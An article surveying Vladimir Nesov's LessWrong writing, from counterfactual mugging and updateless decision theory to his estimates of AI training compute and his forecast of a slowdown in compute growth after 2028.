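# Vladimir Nesov: decision theory and compute forecasts on LessWrong

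## Nesov's public career and the evidence for it

Vladimir Nesov is a long-standing writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. He is known there for two bodies of work, some fifteen years apart. According to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*, he introduced counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009. In this thought experiment, a reliable predictor asks an agent for money after a lost coin toss. In the 2020s he began estimating how much computing power goes into training AI models, and he used those estimates to forecast a slowdown. He also writes about futures in which humanity survives advanced AI but never regains control of the world. Almost all of this work appeared as forum posts and comments, many of them replies to other people, and the forum is also the source of almost everything an outsider can learn about his career.

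The oldest of his venues is Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote long series of essays there on human error, probability and machine intelligence, and he seeded LessWrong with them in February 2009. Both dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on a public wiki. Any LessWrong user can post, and readers vote posts and comments up or down. By August 2011 the site had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than two dozen places, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The Alignment Forum is a companion site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

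Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, the non-profit behind much of this, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its first aim was to build a "Friendly" self-improving AI, meaning one whose goals would stay good for people. Its full name was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, abbreviated as SIAI or SI in old forum threads. It sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at the end of 2012, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. That spring it cut back on public outreach in favour of mathematical research.

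### The Overcoming Bias comments

Nesov's public record starts in the comments on Overcoming Bias. LessWrong imported those comments along with Yudkowsky's essays, and Nesov's appear under the account vladimir_nesov2, separate from his later account, Vladimir_Nesov. They must date from between November 2006 and early 2009, and their subjects narrow the range. In one, he defends phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, in reply to a Yudkowsky essay from August 2007. A remark on terminal and instrumental values matches an essay from November 2007, some remarks on conformity match essays from late December 2007, and a dispute over discount rates matches posts from January 2008. So he had been arguing with Yudkowsky in public for about a year and a half before counterfactual mugging.

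Nesov contradicts Yudkowsky about as often as he supports him. For example, he granted that the concept of phlogiston predicts nothing, but thought it could still be useful as a tag that groups the processes involving fire and so directs the search for a better theory.

Nesov uses probability for nearly everything in these comments. Another commenter, Caledonian, had raised the problem that any justification seems to need a further one, leading to a regress. Nesov replied that this is a problem for all-or-nothing reasoning. Degrees of belief escape it in the way Achilles catches the tortoise, because infinitely many shrinking steps can add up to a finite distance. Suppose the doubt at the first level is 1/10, at the next 1/100, then 1/1000 and so on. The total is 1/9, and most of the original confidence survives. But doubts of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, and their sum grows without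 limit. Nesov assumed that higher-level doubts behave like the first series, which is what a sceptic would dispute.

His argument about Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s was stronger. A volunteer judged the length of lines after several other people had all given the same wrong answer, and the pressure to conform stopped growing once there were about three of them. Yudkowsky had reasoned that if people were conforming rationally, fifteen dissenters ought to count as much stronger evidence than three. Nesov replied that a sane person should think it far less likely that his own eyes have failed than that something else explains the others' answers, so a moderate number of extra dissenters ought to change little. The others were in fact actors working for Asch. Nesov also made the related point that a million arguments against a belief can carry almost no weight if they depend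 on one another in a way nobody has noticed.

A commenter with the initials HA called cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of later revival, a leap of faith towards a benefit whose likelihood nobody could estimate. Nesov replied that probability exists for exactly such cases. Someone with no knowledge and no hints can pick starting probabilities at random, make sure those of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to one, and adjust them as evidence turns up. In practice, he added, people have some leanings to start from. This answers the objection that no estimate is possible, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. When there is little evidence, the final probability mostly reflects the starting one, so two people who follow his method faithfully can reach opposite decisions about whether to sign up. When a different commenter complained that cryonics and the singularity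 had nothing to do with overcoming bias, Nesov replied that they did, because a debiased look had most to offer on controversial subjects.

Nesov's comments about future selves came in a discussion of whether it makes sense to care what happens to space colonists who travel so far that nobody on Earth can interact with them again. He held that a person's own future self is in the same position. Nobody interacts with tomorrow's self, but today's decisions shape it, and the laws of physics ensure that a very similar structure exists tomorrow. On this account, hunger is a drive that makes you "manufacture" a fed future-you. Nesov saw no difference in principle between the two cases. Tomorrow's self will remember today and the colonists' descendants will not, but he considered that a matter of similarity between two physical structures. He similarly held that a discount rate reflects how much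 effect present effort can have later on, not how much later events matter in themselves.

In an autobiographical comment, Nesov wrote that he began to think seriously about rationality only once he was thinking about AI, and in particular about grounding, the problem of how symbols inside a machine come to mean anything. The problem became clearer to him when he saw meaning, communication, correctness and understanding as ways of describing probabilistic relations between a representation and what it represents. He then applied the idea to human reasoning. "It was the enigma of AI that acted as a catalyst in my case," he wrote. Yudkowsky's readers often went the other way, from essays on bias to an interest in AI.

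### Did he hold a post at the institute?

By August 2011 the Singularity Institute had a research associates programme and wanted people like LessWrong's decision theorists for it. It planned to invite another four to eight associates who worked on AI, decision theory and neighbouring fields. It also planned to use LessWrong for collaborative problem-solving, modelled on the site's earlier progress on decision theory.

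The title of associate came with no salary. The institute said it could not support associates to work full time, but it encouraged their research in smaller ways, such as paying for travel to conferences where they presented relevant academic work. The scheme was appealing because it added research at almost no cost. Under the budget in the strategic plan, the institute could take on more associates if donations held steady, but it could hire two full-time researchers only if it raised an extra $500,000.

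It remains unconfirmed whether Nesov was ever a research associate. The 2011 plan names no associates, and a LessWrong thread announcing three new ones gives their names only in a linked notice. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute that February, the staff did not list Nesov among the full-time employees, but this would be expected whether he was an unpaid associate or had no post at all. MIRI's *Our Team*, in a copy from December 2024, lists only Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy as research associates. Nesov's absence from that list is not evidence against his having been one earlier, because it also omits Roman Yampolskiy, Joshua Fox, Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard, who between them wrote the associates' four peer-reviewed papers in 2012.

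Two older exchanges bear on the question but do not answer it. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post from about 2010, argued that the institute's publicity was doing harm. Its writer recalled raising this one July, when Nesov suggested taking it up with the institute directly, and then corresponded with its president, Michael Vassar. Nesov's suggestion sounds like the advice of a sympathetic outsider, though a volunteer or an associate might have said the same. The other exchange took place around August 2010, in the discussion of Roko's *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010). Somebody asked a contributor to the site's decision theory whether the institute funded his research. He answered that it did not and promised to say more by e-mail, and a follow-up comment calls him Vladimir. At least two Vladimirs were working on decision theory on LessWrong at the time,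 so he may not have been Nesov. The exchange also probably predates the associates programme.

### Chronology, namesakes and gaps

Nesov is easy to confuse with Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, also wrote on decision theory, and also left early comments under a separate account. The tone of their early comments helps to tell them apart. Slepnev told Yudkowsky that he had been reading along for about a year, liked the essays on quantum mechanics, and found them "already pretty religious", whereas Nesov tended to defend Yudkowsky's choice of subjects and quarrel over details. Other namesakes are easier to distinguish from Nesov. Vladimir_Golovin3 left a few admiring comments on Yudkowsky's essays and no posts. In *All of Vladimir's Comments + Replies*, a user who goes simply by Vladimir writes about status and self-confidence and recalls starting to read Yudkowsky's essays only after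 getting older.

Nesov's early years are reasonably well attested. He commented on Overcoming Bias in 2007 and 2008, posted about counterfactual mugging in March 2009, within weeks of LessWrong's opening, and took part in the exchange about publicity a year or so later. He was still a regular in December 2011, when Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's new executive director, answered LessWrong users' questions on video. Nesov joined a quarrel about grammar under the post, which carries Muehlhauser's user name, lukeprog. One user had complained that leaving out "the" before "Singularity Institute" made the organisation sound like a scam, and had offered his own dislike as evidence. Another mocked the idea that a personal dislike could be Bayesian evidence of anything. Nesov's only contribution would have fit the Overcoming Bias threads of four years earlier. He said that one's own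 dislike is clearly some evidence of other people's, that the real question is how much, and that the votes on the comments add more.

He may have posted less in the decade after that, or posted in threads that attracted less notice. Without yearly counts of his comments, any claim about a quiet period is a guess.

By the end of 2024 Nesov was writing often and at length. About ten of the comments on his Alignment Forum profile date from roughly autumn 2024 through January 2025, judging by their discussion of computing clusters then coming online and models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 soon after release. Most are about the computing power used for particular models. Some contain several paragraphs of arithmetic with footnotes, and in several he corrects other people's figures, including an estimate of a data centre's electricity use that he found was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.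 He also discusses functional decision theory, which is related to the ideas he worked on in 2009, in a comment asking how an agent can reason about its surroundings through computations that need not literally exist in them.

Little of this work reached journals, partly because of policy in the circle Nesov wrote for. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), Muehlhauser explained that the institute saw academic publishing as a poor use of time, because journals added delays of four months to two years and more people read the blog posts anyway. His main example was decision theory. Yudkowsky had posted open problems, LessWrong users had proposed solutions and improved on them, and the work had moved on to a workshop and a mailing list. Readers objected at once, and one asked where the progress was if the institute was solving the most important problems in mathematics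 and philosophy. Muehlhauser largely conceded the point and said that 30 to 40 papers were waiting for someone to write them up.

Under this policy, whatever Nesov contributed by e-mail or on a closed mailing list is invisible, so his public posts may give a lopsided picture of his share in joint work. Forum comments are also far better evidence of what someone thought on a given day than of their employment, training or influence. Many of Nesov's comments make full sense only next to the remark they answer, and LessWrong users can edit their remarks later. In the grammar quarrel of December 2011, for example, Nesov's defence of personal dislike as evidence is still there, but the user who started the quarrel later cut the passage about his own ear for language that had caused most of the offence.

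## Counterfactual mugging and the LessWrong work on decision theory

Nesov posed the problem in a short post of March 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor used in LessWrong puzzles, appears and tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. Your decision now affects nothing else.

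Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and earns nothing.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. You hadn't heard of the game before the coin landed, so you couldn't have signed a contract that would fine you for refusing. You will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying is worthless. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, another copy of you might be collecting the prize, so he added that this coin lands tails in practically all worlds. He then asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit was "an example of winning". Yudkowsky had taught his readers that rationalists should win, and LessWrong's reference page on the problem credits Nesov with noticing that this slogan could also count against paying.

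### Why the standard theories lead to refusal

Philosophers have mostly argued over two theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, which lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque one. The million is there only if the predictor expected you to leave the clear box. Under causal decision theory, you choose the act with the best effects, so you take both boxes, since the money is already in place. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, so you take only the opaque box and very probably find the million.

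In counterfactual mugging, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay. The causal theorist refuses because paying cannot change how the coin fell. The evidential theorist counts correlations as well as causes, but has already seen tails, and so has ruled out the heads branch, where being a payer would be evidence of a reward. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdicts. An evidential theorist can therefore do well on Newcomb's problem and still turn down a policy with an expected value of $4,950.

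The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) five months later. An agent that follows UDT pays, because it picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything and keeps to that policy whatever it then sees.

### Dai's rule

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) called the problem "the biggest hornet's nest I've ever seen on LW". In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, then unpublished, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. This works for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is in effect running the same computation. But in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a July 2009 post about problems he couldn't solve, Yudkowsky wrote that he had no general theory that recommended paying a counterfactual mugger. One reader promised a solution but reported after four hours of trying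 that they hadn't found one.

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* followed in August. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all its memories and sense data. It must return an output, Y.

The algorithm first works out what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X would receive Y. The choice of Y would also determine the result of any program that must logically agree with S, such as an accurate predictor's model of S.

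Next, it treats the world as a program with S running somewhere inside. It usually can't tell which program the world is, so Dai gave it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over the ways they might run, E1, E2, E3 and so on. For each possible Y it forms a probability distribution, P_Y, over those runs. It then returns the Y that makes this sum largest:

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) × U(E1, E2, E3, …)

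The algorithm does not remove programs from the list when observations rule them out. It uses observations only through X, which identifies the call to S that the algorithm is answering.

Counterfactual mugging was Dai's first example. Suppose the AI starts with $100, cares only about money, and gives equal weight to a heads world and a tails world. If S pays on hearing "tails", the AI ends with $0 in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the AI ends with $100 in both. The average gain from paying is the same $4,950 as before, and hearing "tails" doesn't change it.

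An updateless agent can still learn. In Dai's second example, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Each history of draws is a different input, so the AI can give a different answer after each, and its best answers match those of an agent that updates in the ordinary way.

Most of the difficulty is in forming P_Y. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition" module and did not specify how it would work. The AI pays only if, according to the module, the AI's choice makes Omega's prediction match. Dai also left open how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

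Yudkowsky congratulated Dai, but thought the theory had a consequence that was very hard to accept. He imagined a coin toss after which you wake in a red room if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and an astronomical number of other copies wake in green ones. An updateless agent that wakes in a red room still acts as if the odds were even, because there is one red-room copy either way. It is tempting to infer tails instead, since after heads almost every copy would see green.

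### How much came from Nesov

In the same exchange Yudkowsky tentatively credited the problem to Gary Drescher, author of *Good and Real*. Dai corrected him, writing that Nesov had come up with both the problem and the solution of not updating, and that Dai's own part was to understand the idea and restate it in a form that was easier to follow. Nesov said that he had been talking about not updating for months and had built the problem to show where it applied. He didn't think the idea was very new, and saw it as ordinary maximisation of expected value applied to a whole strategy instead of a single act. By 19 August, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky was crediting "Nesov and Dai" with "their updateless decision theory".

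The debt is on record, acknowledged by the person with the most reason to play it down, but its size is harder to judge. Dai later recalled that he first moved toward an updateless approach because of puzzles about anthropic reasoning (what to infer from being one observer rather than another), so he might have got there without counterfactual mugging.

The scenario also had precursors. Drescher's book contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent works out that the large box is empty. Drescher argued that the agent should still give up the $1,000. He thought Nesov's version was simpler and more dramatic. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* found another precursor, by a writer named von Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. It is unclear whether Nesov knew of either.

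Dai also advised Nesov to write longer posts, because readers almost needed to have had the same idea already to understand his scattered comments. That makes it hard to tell which ideas people took from Nesov and which they worked out themselves.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is even (it is 8). Had it been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would pay in the even case. Unlike a coin toss, the digit could not have turned out differently. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that this difference matters, since someone who hasn't calculated the digit is as ignorant of it as of the coin toss.

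He was answering an objection from another thread that an agent able to compute the digit seems to win both ways by paying only when the digit is odd. If it is odd, an accurate prediction will show the agent paying, so the agent collects the prize. If it is even, the agent keeps its $100. Nesov replied that Omega takes the agent's program, finds the test "is this digit odd?", replaces the result with "false", and runs the edited program, rather than predicting what the agent will really do. The edited program refuses to pay, so the agent gets no prize.

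That surgery makes the logical case harder. The coin is an input, so Omega can change it without touching the agent's code, but the agent works out the digit for itself, perhaps in several places at once. Dai asked how anyone could compute what the agent would do if Omega's question were about the number 0 instead of the digit, and 0 were odd. He concluded that there is no objective answer and that the result depends on how Omega edits the agent. An agent that knew Omega's code would do best to rewrite itself to suit that code, and if such problems are fair tests, no decision algorithm passes them all. Nesov thought the two cases differed only in degree. What an agent knows about a distant digit comes from one local procedure, which is easy to find and change, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything it knows.

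Dai's objection was stronger, because Nesov could say where an easy edit should go but had no rule for the hard ones. Dai later suggested a repair in which the agent considers that it might be the edited copy, and so distrusts its own calculation. Nesov replied that he would now explain the matter differently and that he still had serious gaps in his understanding.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes an AI that must write a program to face Omega on its behalf, with the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program can. Telling the program to pay amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI should accept. But it has then built a program that hands over money even when the answer is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. The writer saw no solution, and noted that Nesov had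 an idea which was still too hard to parse. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), participants were still working on the conflict between a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and should pay, and a smart one.

### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Nesov's next work also dealt with the module Dai had left unexplained. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) starts from an oddity in UDT, which treats the world as a program without inputs. The program's code already fixes its output, so an agent seems to have nothing left to control.

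His example was Newcomb's problem. The world program contains the agent, which returns 1 for one box or 2 for both, and a predictor, which fills the opaque box. The predictor always returns the same answer as the agent, though its code may look quite different. The output of the world program is the money won. The agent doesn't know this output, but it can search for proofs about it, and it finds two:

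- if agent = 1, then world = 1,000,000
- if agent = 2, then world = 1,000

The agent therefore returns 1. This makes the premise of the first statement true, so the world's output is 1,000,000. Nesov called such a set of statements a moral argument, because proving them gives the agent a reason to act. The agent has controlled a fixed program by settling a fact about itself that implies a fact about the program. Nesov named this ambient control, because the influence runs through every place where the agent's decision makes a logical difference, including the predictor.

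But the agent returns 1, so "agent = 2" is false, and in logic anything follows from a false premise. "If agent = 2, then world = 1,000,000,000" is therefore also true, and an agent that proved it would take both boxes. Nesov answered that an agent normally can't prove what it will do before it decides, so it can't reach the absurd conclusions. The discussion under the post produced a safeguard, which is to have the agent perform any action it proves it won't perform. A consistent agent can then never prove an action impossible.

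A month later he dropped the requirement that the world be a program and allowed any set of axioms that defines an outcome. The agent then had to use proofs to discover the utility function, which measures how good each action would be, because the problem's statement no longer included it.

Nesov credited Yudkowsky with suggesting that a decision can act at more points than the agent's own location, and Dai with describing the first scheme of this kind. He credited Slepnev with finding an algorithm that uses proofs to reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Slepnev mentioned under the post that he and Nesov had exchanged many e-mails. The wiki entry *Ambient Decision Theory*, which Nesov wrote with others, describes the theory as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic in place of the mathematical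 intuition module. That made the reasoning explicit, but only for toy worlds. One commenter pointed out that in a complicated world, an agent may find no useful proofs in reasonable time.

### Objections to paying

Many readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* could not see why they should care about a branch that never happened. The usual reply was to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega told you that you would have received $10,000 if it hadn't predicted you'd refuse to pay after tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person, you have to pay when the coin lands tails.

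This reply conflates a disposition with an act. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher and causal decision theorist, discussed the difference in a 2018 interview about Newcomb's problem with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. She said that committing yourself in advance to a theory is a different action from later doing what the theory recommends. A causal theorist can therefore make the commitment while there is still time, and hold that someone who never made it should keep the $100. Nesov thought there is always a kind of commitment, because whatever you do on hearing the news carries out a conditional plan that was already running in your head. In his view, that plan is what should be evaluated.

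A later LessWrong discussion introduced a symmetrical version, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. Payers end up $9,900 ahead every time and refusers get nothing, so an agent that cares only about what actually happens to it has reason to want a policy of paying. In Nesov's original, however, a payer who sees tails loses $100 and would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads. The dispute is over whether rationality applies to policies or to acts, which calculating the payoffs can't settle.

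In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov wrote that he had first believed people should pay, then decided they shouldn't, because a human brain probably stops caring about the lost branch once it learns the result. By September 2009 he was unsure about human brains and trusted the theory in the meantime.

Another objection reverses the problem by imagining No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Nesov replied that the policy is to pay in exactly the situation he described, not to pay anyone who asks. Yudkowsky said he would collect from No-mega only if it asked what he would do knowing about No-mega. But a commenter raised a real difficulty by asking why an agent that must ignore the fact that the coin fell tails may take into account the fact that it met Omega and not No-mega.

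To be consistent, the agent must estimate how likely each meeting is before either happens. Let p be the chance of No-mega. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better while p is below about 33%. Defenders of paying add that there is no more reason to expect No-mega than a third being who rewards the opposite conduct, so the exotic cases roughly cancel out. They may be right, but the advice to pay then depends on a judgement about prior probabilities that the original problem didn't appear to need.

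Slepnev wanted a mathematical formulation, and he described two tasks that each involve writing a program that prints 0 or 1. In the first, printing 1 loses $100. In the second, printing 1 wins $10,000 or loses $100 with equal probability. The right answers are obviously 0 and 1 respectively, and he accused Nesov and Yudkowsky of insisting, for grand philosophical reasons, that one program must be best at both tasks. He asked for a problem stated in the same style that would give their theories any nontrivial application. Nesov replied that this was work in progress, and that he would have written it up if he could state everything clearly. Dai's program for the mugging comes closest to what Slepnev wanted, because a single function determines both the reply to Omega's request and Omega's prediction. By August 2010 Slepnev was publishing such formal models himself, and Nesov was building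 on them.

Greaves also said in her interview that nobody had written up updateless, timeless and functional decision theory as precisely and rigorously as the causal and evidential theories, and she doubted whether they were genuine competitors yet. Functional decision theory is the umbrella term that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017 for theories like UDT, according to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he objected that they didn't explain how to work out what would happen under an impossible supposition. Dai had found the same gap in 2009 by asking about an odd 0.

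Some of the disagreement may be about what a decision theory is for. Philosophers mostly ask what makes a choice rational, and the LessWrong writers mostly ask what algorithm to build into a machine. A causal theorist can accept that a machine that always refuses Omega would be badly designed.

### UDT after 2009

Dai has come to doubt UDT more than most of his critics do. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) he wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. He now counted several problems, most of them wide open, instead of the one large open problem philosophers once had. For example, UDT assumes an agent that can read its own source code, which humans can't do. It also assumes that the agent cares no more about itself than about its copies, while humans seem to care more about themselves.

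One of Nesov's problems goes back to the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. You submit an AI to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that uses Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. The opponent thinks your AI is equally likely to be a timeless reasoner, which will make the same choice as the opponent, or a causal reasoner, which will defect. It therefore expects an average of 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Your AI then gets 6 if it is a causal reasoner and 5 if it is a timeless one. Causal reasoners can therefore do better in a population of more sophisticated agents, which is awkward for timeless decision theory because its main selling point was that its followers win.

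Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, disagreed with Dai's pessimism. She conceded that the problems were open and that none of the old formal versions of UDT was correct. But she thought her own research had since made progress on the problems, and that it supported the intuition behind UDT and many of the choices UDT recommends in particular cases. Dai replied that a solution to a philosophical problem often looks close until new difficulties appear.

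In Nesov's 2010 example, the predictor was a specific program inside the world, and the agent could prove things about it. His mid-2020s comment on functional decision theory goes further by considering computations that need not exist in the world.

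## How he estimates AI training compute and why he forecast a slowdown

Companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train a large AI model. Nesov estimates it from facts that are easier to find, mainly the number and type of chips at a data centre and the electricity the site draws. To get the total in FLOP (arithmetic operations), he multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, the share of that speed the training run uses, and the length of the run.

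Take the systems that trained Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in 2024. Each had about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and an H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros). Nesov assumes 40% utilisation and a run of 3.5 months, or about 9.2 million seconds:

100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 9.2e6 ≈ 3.7e26 FLOPs

He rounds this down to 3e26. The total also depends on the number format. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers (FP8) as on 16-bit ones (BF16), so the same run can count for twice as many FLOPs.

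Utilisation and run length are the weak points in Nesov's estimates. In spring 2025 he checked both against Meta's disclosures about its Llama 4 Behemoth model. He found 20% utilisation and a run of about two months, for a total of 5e25 FLOPs on 32,000 H100s. His usual assumptions would have given a total two to five times too high, depending on the number format.

The method is still good enough to correct large errors. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reportedly trained its V3 model for $5.5 million, while OpenAI's GPT-4, trained on the older chips of 2022, cost $100 million. Nesov calculated that about 4,000 H100s using FP8 could have trained GPT-4 in 2024, while DeepSeek used the equivalent of about 1,500 for V3. He concluded that on equal hardware, GPT-4 needed to cost only about three times as much as V3, not twenty.

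### What a gigawatt costs

Data centres are usually described by their power draw, and reports of what they cost vary widely. In *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, Nesov broke down the cost of one gigawatt (GW) of computing with Nvidia chips:

| | Cost to build | Useful life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and power supply | $10–15bn | 10–15 years | $1–2bn |
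| Servers, networking and labour | $30–35bn | about 5 years | $6–7bn |
| Electricity and maintenance | – | – | $2–2.5bn |
| Total | $40–50bn | – | $9–11bn |

A cloud provider has to recover the price of the servers before they wear out, so it asks for a five-year contract worth $55–65bn, including its profit. The same gigawatt can therefore appear in the news as $10bn (the buildings, or one year's use), $30bn (the hardware), $45bn (the whole site) or $60bn (the contract).

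### The forecast of spring 2025

Nesov set out his forecast in *Slowdown After 2028*, which was online by 1 May 2025. It starts from the largest training systems at two-year intervals.

| Year | Chips | Total speed (FLOP per second) | Cost | Training run (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2e18 | – | 2e25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1e20 | $4–5bn | 3e26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1e21 | $22–28bn | 4e27 |
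| 2028, if the trend holds | – | 1.5e22 | $140bn | 5e28 |

The speed of the largest system rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55 times a year. Some of this growth comes from better chips, since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. The rest comes from spending, which grows about 2.35 times a year. At that pace, a 2028 system would cost $140bn, which Nesov thought borderline plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770bn, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable by then.

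Once spending levels off, computing power grows only by a factor of 1.4 a year. It rises about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold rise takes about 22 years, until about 2050. Nesov wrote in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, his running page of short posts, that this matters because if AI has not crossed a transformative threshold before the slowdown, it becomes less likely to cross one in any given year afterwards.

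Nesov's forecast of a slowdown assumes that AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, he reasoned that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns about $100bn a year, as today's technology giants do. That could pay for roughly one $200bn project every two years. AI that can do a good part of human work would draw on a job market worth tens of trillions of dollars, which would remove that limit on spending. He added that he did not particularly expect the slow scenario, but couldn't confidently rule it out.

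Nesov had earlier argued against a predicted slowdown. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a 2024 forecast, gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips would soon slow because no single site could supply enough electricity. Its author later added a note saying the claim was probably wrong, since companies seemed able to spread a run over several sites, and cited a comment by Nesov among the reasons.

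### The supply of text

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, only some are active for each token (a word or part of a word). With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more, and the compute-optimal choice is the one that predicts text best.

For Llama 3, a model in which every parameter is always active, Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was optimal. A January 2025 paper on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models found that a model using 1/32 of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter, or about 240. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per active parameter per token, so a run of 4e27 FLOPs needs about 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion tokens.

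That is more than all of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Developers can reuse text, and a 2023 study found that up to about five passes over the same data work nearly as well as new data. Two recent models had used 36 and 40 trillion tokens, so five passes over that much text would supply up to 200 trillion. But the 2028 run would need 1,400 trillion, or 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, and Nesov doubted that this would work well.

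One reader thought that repeating training data might stop helping sooner, because very large datasets already contain many texts with similar content. For example, a model may learn little more from ten thousand descriptions of churches than how to describe a church. Nesov replied that the usual scaling laws already include this effect, since each further gain takes exponentially more data, and that progress continues as long as the data is new.

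### Does reasoning training add anything?

The other way to improve a model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025 with its R1 model. Nesov thought RLVR might mostly draw out abilities the model already had after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text.

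His main evidence was a paper by Yue and colleagues that compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. The RLVR-trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 400. RLVR can make that rare success reliable, but these results suggest it also makes the model fail on some problems it could occasionally solve before.

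More training did not raise the crossing point and sometimes lowered it. Nesov inferred that the original model's score at that point might be an upper limit even with much more RLVR. This was a long extrapolation, since the runs he cited had only 150 to 450 training steps. He acknowledged that with more compute, RLVR might create new abilities, as reinforcement learning had done for the game-playing program AlphaZero, and he expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

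A commenter offered DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as a counterexample, because its score on a set of mathematical proofs kept rising between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts. Nesov answered that this doesn't show whether the model had overtaken its base model, whose score might also keep rising. Another commenter made the harder objection that even if RLVR only makes a model's rare successes reliable, the improved model can write training data for a new base model. That model will have rare successes of its own, and the cycle can repeat. In mathematics and coding, where a computer can filter out errors, this could improve models a lot.

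### Replies on the pace of computing

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepted the argument about computing but expected its effects later, because companies take time to learn to use large systems well and research on better methods can continue on existing chips for a while. If growth in computing slowed sharply by 2029, he expected progress to look much slower only around 2031 or 2032. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), he also estimated the lag at perhaps two to three years and named a shortage of chip factories as another possible cause of the slowdown.

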